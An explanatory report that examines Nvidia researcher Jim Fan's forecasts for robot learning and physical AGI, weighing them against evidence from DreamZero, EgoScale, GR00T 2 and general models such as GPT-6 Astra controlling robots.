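# Jim Fan's views on the pace of AI progress and AGI timelines

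## Who Jim Fan is and what he has forecast

Jim Fan is a director of AI and distinguished scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, where he co-leads a research group that builds AI for robots and video games. Since 2024 he has forecast dates for a breakthrough in robot learning, humanoid robots in daily life, and what he now calls physical AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would be able to do the range of physical tasks a person can. His forecasts are mainly about physical work, while other AGI forecasts tend to be about work at a computer.

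Fan predicts that robotics will improve with data and computing power, as language models did. He expects machines to master reasoning before motor skill, with capable humanoids to follow and robotics solved by 2040.

### From screens to robots

Fan's first project in the field was World of Bits, a software agent that read the pixels on a computer screen and operated the keyboard and mouse. Almost everything people do on a computer passes through that interface, and Fan describes the project as his first attempt at AGI. He worked on it with his mentors, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, as an intern at OpenAI in the summer of 2016. He had nothing else to do before starting his PhD at Stanford, and friends had advised him to join the new startup. He tells the story in *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*, a podcast interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia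 Capital put on YouTube on 17 September 2024.

It fell well short. The team trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. The agent learned the tasks the team had designed for it, but it couldn't be relied on to follow arbitrary instructions in plain language. Fan's work since then has focused on the generality that World of Bits lacked.

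From 2016 to 2021, Fan worked at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the ImageNet image-recognition project, while her laboratory was moving from labelling pictures to training agents that look around and act. He then joined Nvidia, where he began with the game Minecraft. His MineDojo project gathered videos, wiki pages and forum posts about the game to train agents to play it. Imbue's podcast episode *Jim Fan, NVIDIA* (March 2023) introduces him by the project's Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the same episode, he forecasts that prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to a language model, will become irrelevant. A successor to MineDojo, Voyager, used the language model GPT-4 to play by writing small programs. It used error messages to retry programs that failed, and stored those that worked in a library for reuse. It also chose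 its own tasks, following a single standing instruction to find as many new items as possible.

Fan's team also applied language models to robotics. In Eureka, a language model wrote the reward function, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training and that a specialist would normally write by hand. A five-fingered robot hand trained this way learned to spin a pen. In March 2024, Nvidia announced Project GR00T, its effort to build a general-purpose model for humanoid robots. GR00T became the main work of GEAR (Generalist Embodied Agent Research), the group Fan co-leads.

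In all of this, Fan prefers to keep the model simple and put the effort into the data it learns from, an approach he calls "data maximalist, model minimalist". Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*, an undated write-up of a class Fan gave to startup founders, traces this preference to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that replaced elaborate hand-built pipelines with a direct mapping from pixels to labels. Someone who thinks this way will naturally expect robotics to progress as language AI did, which is useful context for his forecast dates.

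### The vocabulary of the forecasts

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a body, either a robot or a character in a simulated world. Fan treats the two as one problem because both take in video and other sensor readings and output actions, which are keystrokes in a game and motor commands on a robot. He told Sequoia Capital that robots are harder because a game agent trains and plays in the same world, while a robot trained in simulation has to work in the real world, where the physics is slightly different.

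In a 2023 TED talk he proposed the foundation agent, one model that works across many skills, many bodies and many worlds, real or virtual. Fan wrote when the video came out that an agent that masters 10,000 varied simulated realities "may well generalize to our physical world", which would be the 10,001st. The idea extends domain randomization, in which engineers train a robot in thousands of simulations at once, each with slightly different gravity, friction or weight. Fan's team used this technique in DrEureka, where a language model chose how much to vary the physics. The resulting robot dog could balance and walk on a yoga ball in the real world with no further training. One skill on one robot is weak evidence that an agent could handle any body in any world, and Fan set no deadline for the idea. Sequoia Capital wrote in its introduction to the 2024 interview that he expected such an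 agent within "the next few years", but in the interview itself he said only "ultimately" and "in the future".

Fan borrows the terms "system one" and "system two" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He uses system one to mean fast, unconscious motor control, such as the tiny adjustments of the fingers around a cup of water, and system two to mean slow, deliberate reasoning and planning. Fan roughly estimated that system two might make one decision a second, while system one might make a thousand. This difference makes it hard to fit both into a single model, and in 2024 he considered it an open question whether anyone should try.

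Fan's best-known forecast, of a "GPT-3 moment for robotics", concerns only system one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could handle many kinds of text task without separate training for each. Fan means the first robot model whose motor skills generalise as broadly. His test case is the verb "open". Opening a door, a window, a bottle and a phone takes four different sets of movements, and people switch between them without effort, which no robot model could do in 2024.

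There are two competing designs for that model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adds an action output to a model trained on images and text, so it turns a camera picture and an instruction into a movement. In 2024 Fan described this recipe as building on the general abilities of existing models and adding actions on top. By 2026 he had moved to the world action model, or WAM, which predicts future video and the robot's actions together. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains the difference with the example of a robot pushing a part into a slot, where a WAM has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, is a WAM. According to 网易's *英伟达机器人开源撞上Fable 5.2发布！* (2026), Fan introduced it there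 as a system-one model that is quick enough to run on the robot itself and easy for a separate reasoning model to direct.

The choice of design affects what data a robot can learn from. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely, often to record training data. This produces the pictures paired with motor commands that a VLA needs, but slowly. Fan estimates that a robot yields about three hours of data a day in practice. Egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing a task, is far easier to collect but contains no motor commands. A WAM can still learn from it, because half of what it does is predict the next picture. According to 网易, Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of egocentric video, 23,500 hours of teleoperation and some 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers. Teleoperation made up about 5% of the total.

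The last term is the physical Turing test, which Fan presented in a May 2025 talk, Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test*. Suppose a party has wrecked your house. You go to work, and when you come back the rooms are clean and dinner is on the table. If you can't tell whether a person or a robot did it, the robot has passed. Only the result counts, so a robot could pass even if it moved nothing like a human.

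### The forecasts and their deadlines

Most of Fan's dated forecasts come from the September 2024 interview and a talk at Sequoia's yearly conference in San Francisco on 20 April 2026, where he spoke alongside Demis Hassabis and his old mentor Karpathy, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). The table also includes a claim about prices from his appearances in Paris in the summer of 2026, reported in humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026). Where he gave a span of years, the deadline is counted from the month he spoke.

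| Date said | Claim | Deadline implied | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Research breakthrough in robot models (the "GPT-3 moment") | September 2026 to September 2027 | "Pure speculation"; "I hope" |
| September 2024 | Humanoid hardware matures and becomes affordable | September 2026 to September 2027 | "I feel" |
| September 2024 | Humanoids do household chores and elderly care, and work in restaurants, hospitals and factories | 2034 | "I hope", with a warning about non-technical obstacles |
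| September 2024 | Coding agents as good as human software engineers | About 2034 | "I think maybe" |
| September 2024 | Humanoids as reliable and agile as people, or more so | About 2034 | "I think" |
| September 2024 | As many intelligent robots as iPhones | 2034 or later | Conditional: "if we believe" |
| April 2026 | Teleoperation becomes negligible | April 2027 to April 2028 | A range of one to two years |
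| April 2026 | A robot passes the physical Turing test | April 2028 to April 2029 | A range of two to three years |
| April 2026 | Robotics is solved | 2040 | 95% confidence |
| Summer 2026 | $40,000 is about the highest price humanoids will ever have | None; prices should only fall from here | Flat assertion |

As of December 2026 none of these deadlines has passed, though the window for the first two rows has been open since September.

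Some of the rows are much easier to check than others. A price can be checked directly, but "solved" could mean many things, and the "GPT-3 moment" depends on how broadly a model has to generalise before people agree it has arrived. The example of "open" helps, but Fan gave no success rate or list of objects. The aim of the physical Turing test is clearer, but Fan didn't specify how long the robot may take or how many houses it has to clean to pass.

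### From hope to 95%

Fan was cautious about timelines in the 2024 interview. Asked what his group might achieve in one, five and ten years, he called his answer pure speculation, said he hoped for a research breakthrough in two to three years, and would not commit to a prediction for what came after. He said robots in people's homes would need to be cheap and mass-produced, and that safety, privacy and regulation had to be settled, all of which he found harder to predict than the research. Some of this caution was lost in the retelling. The Decoder's *Nvidia researcher Jim Fan expects "GPT-3 moment" for robotics* quotes the word "hope" accurately in its text, but its headline changes it to "expects".

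Fan was even more guarded when founders in the Radical Ventures class asked him about a "GPT-4 moment" for robotics. He avoided giving a precise date and pointed out that early breakthroughs often look unimpressive later. He expected robots to succeed first in factories and automated laboratories, where tasks repeat and conditions vary little, and later in homes.

By April 2026, Fan was predicting that the physical Turing test, a thought experiment the year before, would be passed in two to three years. He also gave 2040 as the end date for the whole field, with 95% confidence. In Paris that summer, he told his audience to "stop laughing" and "start building", according to quotations that humanoid.guide lightly edited.

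Fan's beliefs may have changed less than the contrast in wording suggests. His 2024 hope was about the next two or three years, while his 95% estimate is about the next fourteen, and it makes sense to be more confident that something will happen when it has more time to happen. A fairer comparison is between the human-level humanoids he expected around 2034 and the physical Turing test he now expects robots to pass by 2029. If those are roughly the same achievement, he has brought it forward by about five years in nineteen months. They may not be, since a slow and clumsy robot could still pass the test by leaving a house clean.

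His comparisons with language models have also stayed somewhat cautious. In Paris he called world action models the "GPT-2 moment" for robotics. GPT-2 was GPT-3's weaker predecessor, so the comparison implies that the breakthrough he had hoped for in 2024 was still to come. He also compared the state of robotics to that of language models in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. The two remarks place robotics at slightly different stages, and neither is a sound basis for a schedule.

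### What Nvidia stands to gain

Fan's employer, Nvidia, sells the chips his roadmap would require, a fact he has joked about on stage. He told Sequoia Capital that simulated training data "scales with compute", so a laboratory that buys more graphics processors can give its robots more practice. Training the model takes still more processors, and the finished robot carries another chip to run it. Fan said in 2024 that Nvidia intended the chips, the GR00T model and the simulation tools to become one computing platform for humanoids.

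Giving the software away fits that plan. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia's announcement from the Austin conference, presents the new world action models and simulation tools as open technologies. Fan says developers have downloaded the GR00T models and related datasets more than 10 million times. Even the last training step keeps customers on Nvidia hardware. 网易 reports that teaching GR00T 2 a new task from five demonstrations takes about half an hour on a single RTX 5090, an Nvidia card.

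Nvidia's combined income from robots, cars and drones is still small by its standards. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites Wall Street Journal figures from August that put it at about $10 billion a year, compared with roughly $303 billion in total revenue. Nvidia gains if other companies expect humanoids to arrive on time and start buying hardware early, even if the robots arrive late. Fan's line about robots and iPhones ends by urging an early start, saying that anyone who believes it had better start building today.

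None of this makes his dates wrong, and his hedging in 2024 was hardly a sales pitch. But the commercial interest matters much more for his forecast about teleoperation than for the one about coding agents, which has little to do with selling robots. Simulation and training on enormous quantities of video would replace the hours of human labour that teleoperation takes, and both run on Nvidia's chips.

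## The claim that robotics will scale as language models did

By Fan's "open" test, robotics won't reach its GPT-3 moment until a model can handle doors, bottles and windows it has never seen. A robot that needs a demonstration for every new bottle would fail this test.

Fan expects such a model because of how language software developed. Translation, coding and creative writing once had separate models and training methods. Then GPT-3 and ChatGPT combined these tasks in one general model, which developers could adapt to particular jobs. Fan told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that these "specialized generalists" are almost always far stronger than the specialists they replaced. He thought robotics was still at the specialist stage, with particular robots collecting particular data for particular tasks.

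### Getting round the shortage of motor commands

Language models could learn from text that was already online, but Fan pointed out that nobody can download a robot's motor commands from the internet. In 2024 he proposed mixing three kinds of data. Internet video shows how people handle a huge variety of objects. Simulators record every command and can run 10,000 times faster than real time. Teleoperation supplies a smaller amount of data from real robots.

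Fan hoped that new abilities would emerge as his team scaled up this data mixture and the model trained on it. In 2024 he had little evidence that they would, and said that scaling laws for robotics were "yet to be studied".

By 2026 he had a more definite recipe, which he calls the "great parallel" because it copies the three stages of training a modern language model. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of useful answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward it for getting things right. In Fan's version, a robot model first learns to predict what will happen next in the physical world. Engineers then fine-tune it on robot actions and finish with reinforcement learning.

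The first and largest stage needs only video, which makes the data problem much smaller.

### Why Fan moved from VLAs to world action models

The GR00T models that Fan's group built before GR00T 2 were VLAs. Fan also co-led the project behind a model called DreamZero, and the paper on it criticises the VLA design. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on images and text teaches a VLA what to do but not how to move. Asked to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, a VLA can recognise her from its web training and use the "move" skill it learned from robot data. But it fails to untie a shoelace unless its robot data included untying.

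DreamZero starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters that has already trained on web video. From the camera pictures so far and an instruction, it predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the robot's movements. The paper splits this into two problems:

P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | past, video)

The model is already good at predicting video, so it mainly needs robot data to learn which movements would turn one predicted picture into the next. Ye and colleagues think this takes less data than learning to choose actions directly. Once the robot has moved, real camera pictures replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

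DreamZero was trained on about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed robot, then tested in new places with new objects. On ten tasks missing from the training data, including ironing and untying shoelaces, it made 39.5% progress on average. The VLAs in the same test averaged 16.3%, although they had started with thousands of hours of other robot data. Progress gives partial credit, so these scores overstate how often the models finished a task. On a different robot arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of its attempts. The two VLAs in that test completed 12.5% and 7.5%.

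Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then carried out the bad prediction. That is encouraging for Fan, because robots would then improve whenever video generators do. DreamZero also improved with size, making 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks with 5 billion parameters and 50% with 14 billion. VLAs trained on the same data made no progress at either size. But two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that world action models don't have one yet.

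DreamZero was also slow. Before optimisation it took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team sped this up to about seven plans a second, but only with two GB200s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. VLAs can exceed 20 a second on consumer cards. DreamZero also did poorly at tasks needing sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. Fan's "GPT-2" rating seems about right, since the model attempts many unfamiliar tasks but completes few of them.

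The industry hasn't settled on this design. In April 2026, two months after the DreamZero paper, NVIDIA (2026) released another VLA, GR00T N1.7. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a new VLA built to run on the robot itself.

### How much human video helps

The best-documented scaling result in Fan's own work comes from a VLA. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), another project he co-led, trained one on 20,854 hours of first-person video. The video didn't include motor commands, so the researchers used software to track 21 points on each hand and converted the movement into joint angles for a robot hand. A VLA can therefore also learn from human video, as long as the software can track the hands.

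They trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video, and measured each one's error in predicting hand movements in videos it hadn't seen. The error fell in an almost straight line against the logarithm of the hours, with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 is an exact fit. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

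The paper gives the fitted line as

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where L is the prediction error and D is the number of hours. Taken literally, the formula gives a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. It works if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, and every doubling of the video takes off about 0.002.

Even with that correction, the line has to flatten at some point, because it would otherwise reach zero error at very roughly 3 million hours (the published coefficients are rounded). Language models instead follow a power law, in which every doubling removes a fixed fraction of the reducible error and the curve never reaches zero. Five points over a twentyfold range are barely enough to distinguish the two shapes. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond their data, but Fan's comparison with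 language models depends on doing so.

Other groups have seen similar trends. *Motus2* (2026) found a roughly log-linear fall in error between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of stereo video, which confirms the pattern without extending its range. Dyna Robotics reports a scaling law spanning 1,000 to 1 million hours.

A lower prediction error does not by itself show that a robot can perform a task reliably. In EgoScale, task scores rose as the error fell, but the robots had also learned from teleoperated demonstrations of each task, 100 for most tasks and 20 for shirt rolling. The scores also included partial credit. In the card-sorting task, a robot earned 0.5 for picking up a single card, even if it never got the card into the holder. The error also measures only where a hand goes, not how hard it grips. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, similarly notes that video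 of human hands contains no joint torques or sense of touch.

One of the EgoScale tests comes close to Fan's "open" example. Zheng and colleagues gave the robot one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three water bottles, and it unscrewed the caps in 55% of attempts. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt. In this comparison, models trained without the large video set failed, as did models trained without a small set of matched human and robot recordings, only 4 hours of which came from robots. The result is impressive for so little robot data, but the robot still needed a demonstration for each bottle.

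### GR00T 2 and the teleoperation forecast

GR00T 2 applies Fan's recipe with roughly 400,000 hours of egocentric video, about 19 times as much as EgoScale used. This video makes up 92% of its training hours, and teleoperation and gripper demonstrations make up the rest.

Simulation, one of Fan's three sources in 2024, is missing from this mixture. It was still part of the training data for GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA put at about 32,000 hours of real robot and human recordings plus 8,000 hours of simulation. Simulation now has a bigger role after pre-training. Docca describes new tools for training models like GR00T by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and says the company MicroAGI is using them to teach a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables.

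To test whether human video helped, Nvidia's team trained versions of GR00T 2 with none, 1%, 10% and all of it. 网易 reports that average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% with none to 70% with all of it. That is good evidence that human video improves robot skill and not just the prediction of hand movements. It is weaker evidence for a scaling law, because the end points alone don't show the shape of the curve. Much of the model's performance also came from the robot and gripper data, since it reached 50% without human video.

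The results on new tasks are stronger. Across 50 tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration, 71% with one and 95% with five demonstrations, which together took less than three minutes. Docca writes in Nvidia's announcement that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration.

GR00T 2 also partly fixes DreamZero's speed problem. 易 reports that a lighter version, GR00T 2 Turbo, makes a prediction in about 124 milliseconds on the computer inside a humanoid, and a faster controller then carries it out. Nine months earlier, DreamZero needed two data-centre processors to run at a similar rate.

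In April 2026 Fan forecast that teleoperation would become negligible within one to two years. It already makes up a small share of GR00T 2's training hours, 5.4%, but the number of teleoperated hours has gone up. According to NVIDIA, the earlier GR00T N1.6 trained on a few thousand hours of teleoperation, and GR00T 2 used 23,500. Fan estimates that a robot yields three usable hours a day, so recording that much would take about 21 robots working every day for a year.

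The share could still shrink quickly if the supply of video grows as Fan expects. He thought 10 million hours of human video were possible within a year. If Nvidia collected that much and recorded no more teleoperation, the share would drop to about 0.2%, which is negligible. GR00T 2 used only 4% as much video as that. O’Shei puts Nvidia's whole internal collection at one million hours, so it would have to grow tenfold.

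A tiny share of the hours could still be essential. In one GR00T 2 test, a robot learned to place and wet filter paper in a funnel from human demonstrations alone, with no teleoperation for that task, and succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. But the model had also trained on other recordings from the same robot to learn how its body moves. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that human video amplifies robot data rather than replacing it. Fan's forecast looks likely to come true if it is only about hours, but much less likely if he means that robots will soon need no teleoperation at all.

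### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots can get enough data this way. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less data, a difference he calls the "data gap". He proposes instead using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they collect data while they work.

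GR00T 2's human video would take 46 years to watch without a break. Ten million hours, Fan's optimistic number, would take about 1,140 years, or roughly 1% of Goldberg's figure. That still leaves a large gap if an hour of video is equivalent to an hour of reading.

That assumption is very uncertain. Video contains far more information per second than text, although much of it is useless for learning to handle objects. World action models also start from video generators already trained on data from the web, which these totals don't include. Nobody knows how many hours of data a robot needs, so Goldberg's comparison is a good reason to doubt Fan's schedule but doesn't prove that the approach will fail.

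The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder agrees with Fan about the overall direction and with Goldberg about the data shortage. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects robot learning to develop as language models did, but calls it "science rich and data poor". He thinks more imitation won't be enough even if the data becomes available. A language model that only imitates will guess confidently when it lacks the answer, because a guess usually resembles the right answer more closely than "I don't know" does. Reinforcement learning corrects this by scoring the whole attempt on its outcome, which rewards a model for detecting a mistake and recovering from it.

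Vedder sees the same weakness in robots that learn by imitation. People could correct the robot's mistakes on every new task until it became reliable, but he considers that impractical. He would rather rebuild real scenes in a conventional simulator, let the robot practise there by reinforcement learning, and then return it to the real world. Reinforcement learning is the last stage of Fan's great parallel and has the least evidence so far. EgoScale, DreamZero and the main GR00T 2 results all concern learning from recordings.

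### How close the GPT-3 moment is

By Fan's criterion, robotics had not reached its GPT-3 moment by early December 2026. GR00T 2 is the best evidence that it may be near, but the model fails more often than it succeeds when given no demonstrations. Its 95% success rate depends on five demonstrations and about half an hour of extra training for each task, whereas GPT-3 was famous for picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no retraining.

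Even a 95% success rate is low for a robot working alone. If each step of a ten-step chore succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would finish without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A reasoning model supervising GR00T 2 can catch some of these errors, but Fan's criterion is about the motor skill itself.

The forecast is still reasonable. In February, DreamZero completed fewer than a quarter of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks on one robot arm, and by November GR00T 2 averaged 40% on a different robot and different tasks. The two figures can't give a rate of improvement, but robots can now attempt a wide range of things nobody has shown them. They aren't yet reliable, but Fan's window runs until September 2027.

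A direct test would be to tell one model to open a mixed set of unfamiliar doors, windows, bottles and phones, with no demonstrations, and count its successes. None of the experiments above did this. 易 reports that Nvidia plans to release GR00T 2's weights in December 2026, so outside laboratories should be able to run this test well before the prediction period ends.

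## The claim that reasoning comes before motor skill

Fan expected the missing breakthrough to come in system one because he thought language models had already dealt with much of system two. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that very strong models for reasoning, planning and coding already existed, but no robot model could generalise in low-level motor control.

The claim that physical AGI would come after AGI in language is an inference from how he described the two halves of the problem in that interview. He didn't say so outright, and his dates don't support it very well. Looking ten years ahead, he expected coding agents as good as human engineers and humanoids as reliable and agile as people. If reasoning was so far ahead, he should have given the coding agents an earlier date.

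### Why movement would be harder

The usual explanation for such a gap is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could do well at draughts or intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, while abstract reasoning is recent. Fan's example of fingers adjusting around a cup of water fits the paradox, although he didn't name it.

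Fan himself attributed robots' lag in motor skill mostly to a shortage of recorded motor commands. This matters for his forecasts because a lag caused by missing recordings should end soon after the recordings exist, whereas robots could lag for decades if movement is hard because evolution spent so long on it.

Google's researchers had run into the gap between reasoning and motor skill by 2022. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes their SayCan system, in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, like fetching a rag. Separate software had to produce the robot's movements, and that turned out to be the bigger bottleneck.

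SayCan used two linked models. In 2024, Fan left open whether to use linked models or a single one. He thought a single model would be cleaner to maintain. Linked models would need a way to communicate, and he didn't know whether they should use text or their internal numerical representations.

### Coding agents came early

In 2024, Fan allowed ten years for coding agents, which now looks too long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In 30 hours, the models also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check every step. 字母榜's *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026) adds that this took 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents, and that the same number of Claude Opus 5.5 agents got stuck at 27%.

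FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, so a maintainer would still reject much of its work. The test has no score for human engineers, so it can't show whether agents are their equals. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its title from praise for the new models, which is weaker evidence than a test. Fan's forecast runs until about 2034, but agents will probably meet it years before then.

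He also expected coding agents to speed up other development, and they already do in robotics. *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！* (许丽思, 2026) describes how Nvidia used AI agents to plan the training of Microduck, a small walking robot, and to build its ramps and obstacles as 3D models. The robot then practised in 4,096 simulations at once.

### General models begin to control robots

The bigger surprise of 2026 was that general models could operate robots themselves. An early sign came in June, when *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a repeat of an experiment with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed ten months earlier. At that time, Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

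OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to 钛媒体's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, the launch report didn't mention robots, but the model soon topped a robot leaderboard. People joked that GPT itself was the "GPT moment" roboticists had awaited for years.

The leaderboard was for RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for two-armed robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on all 42 in simulation. At each turn, the model received three camera views and the robot's position and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary planning software turned those targets into joint movements, with no robot-trained model involved. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.34%. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Astra also had a written description of each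 task and its scoring stages.

Averaging the results hides a split between reasoning and motor skill, much like Moravec's. Astra succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest possible number, compared with 4.7% for the best robot model. But it succeeded only 2% of the time at building a tower, which the best robot model managed 78.7% of the time. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It succeeded only 4% of the time across all the precision tasks.

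General reasoning ability doesn't explain Astra's lead by itself. Zhang and colleagues gave the same controls to two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, and each succeeded in less than 2% of attempts. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, told TMTPost that Astra's skill comes essentially from understanding three-dimensional space. When his team had it put a flower with a split stem in a vase, it first pinched the two halves of the stem together. He thought this understanding already helped with many physical tasks that weren't dynamic.

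In November, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2 on the same simulated benchmark. 易 reports that it scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. These are probably scores with partial credit, not success rates, because Astra's 29.8% is close to the score of 28.97 that Zhang and colleagues gave it and well above its success rate. Anthropic also showed Fable 5.2 using real robots to unscrew bottle caps and handle a Rubik's cube, but didn't publish success rates for these tasks.

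Astra did much better on RoboLab-120, a simulated set of 120 tasks that test recognising objects, understanding how they relate and following procedures. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a 57.1% success rate, twice that of the best VLA it lists, and 69.2% with ten times the compute. According to 易, Nvidia reached 74.8% in October by running Astra inside an agent framework. *Embo-Harness* (2026) then reached 83.3% with Astra in a different framework. Much of Astra's skill therefore depends on the software around it and on how long it can think.

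Thinking time is a serious limitation. In Nvidia's test, Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose each action. A simulator can pause while Astra chooses, but an object on a real conveyor belt would move out of reach.

Results on real robots are also lower. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

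Astra can learn from demonstrations in its prompt, as GPT-3 learned from examples in text. 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026) describes a test of a method called RoboICL on three tasks with a real robot arm. Without any retraining, average progress rose from 14.45 out of 100 with no demonstration to 78.89 with three. There were only five attempts per condition, and the robot got a peg into its hole in only two of five. In simulation, Astra averaged 80.6 out of 100 at building a tower with one demonstration, and almost always failed without one. Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit from a single demonstration. RoboICL may have worked better because it presents the demonstration in the same format as the robot's own recent actions.

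### From "winter is coming" to "summer"

On the day Astra came out, Fan's team at Nvidia tried it in ASPIRE, a framework in which a coding agent writes a robot's control program, works out why an attempt failed and saves the fixes that work. ASPIRE resembles a version of Voyager, Fan's Minecraft agent, for robots. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that overnight the system reached 99% on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro and 100% on nine tasks from two other benchmarks. Fan called the change a "0 to 1" tsunami for robotics.

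Fan opened his keynote at the Conference on Robot Learning on 9 November with "winter is coming", a joke about what Astra meant for his audience. If a general model can control a robot, researchers may have little reason to build a specialised model. By the end of the talk, he said that summer was here.

Fan argued that better reasoning models make motor models more useful. According to 许丽思, he said they make robotics easier to enter and extend the limits of what robots can do. The important question for him was how to build motor skills that people can easily teach by demonstration and a reasoning model can easily steer. He offered GR00T 2 as the answer. In one demo, Astra identified pieces of rubbish and gave visual guidance on sorting them, while GR00T 2 moved the robot. In another, Astra watched a chemistry experiment and corrected the robot when needed.

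The best numerical support for this arrangement comes from a toy-assembly test that 易 reports. Nvidia's robot tried to assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each. It succeeded 71 to 84 times per toy with GR00T 2 alone, and 97 or 98 times when a reasoning model also checked its progress and called other tools if a part fell or the work stopped.

That is a large gain, and it came from catching and repairing mistakes. But the test only compared GR00T 2 with and without supervision. The reasoning model never controlled the robot alone, so the test leaves open the question behind Fan's joke about winter.

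Longer tasks are still a problem because errors can build up at every step, which makes it very hard for the robot to finish by itself. Fan said his team was working on tasks that last three to five minutes or more, with over 20 steps of walking and handling objects.

### One model or two

The robot maker Galbot ran the missing comparison in simulation. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested Astra alone and together with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In the combined system, π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra accepted it or substituted its own.

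| Simulated test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, success rate | 26% | About 16% (from published results) | 48% |
| Ten RoboLab tasks, success rate | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with five-fingered hands, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

The RoboLab tasks mostly involved picking things up and putting them down with one arm, and adding the VLA made results slightly worse. The VLA helped a lot with the harder RoboDojo tasks, such as folding clothes and building a tower, where Astra used it to control 85.6% of the steps. The results differ partly because Galbot used a version of π0.5 trained on the RoboDojo tasks, while RoboLab offers no training data for its tasks. A motor model seems to be worth adding when it has been trained on the task and the task involves a lot of contact.

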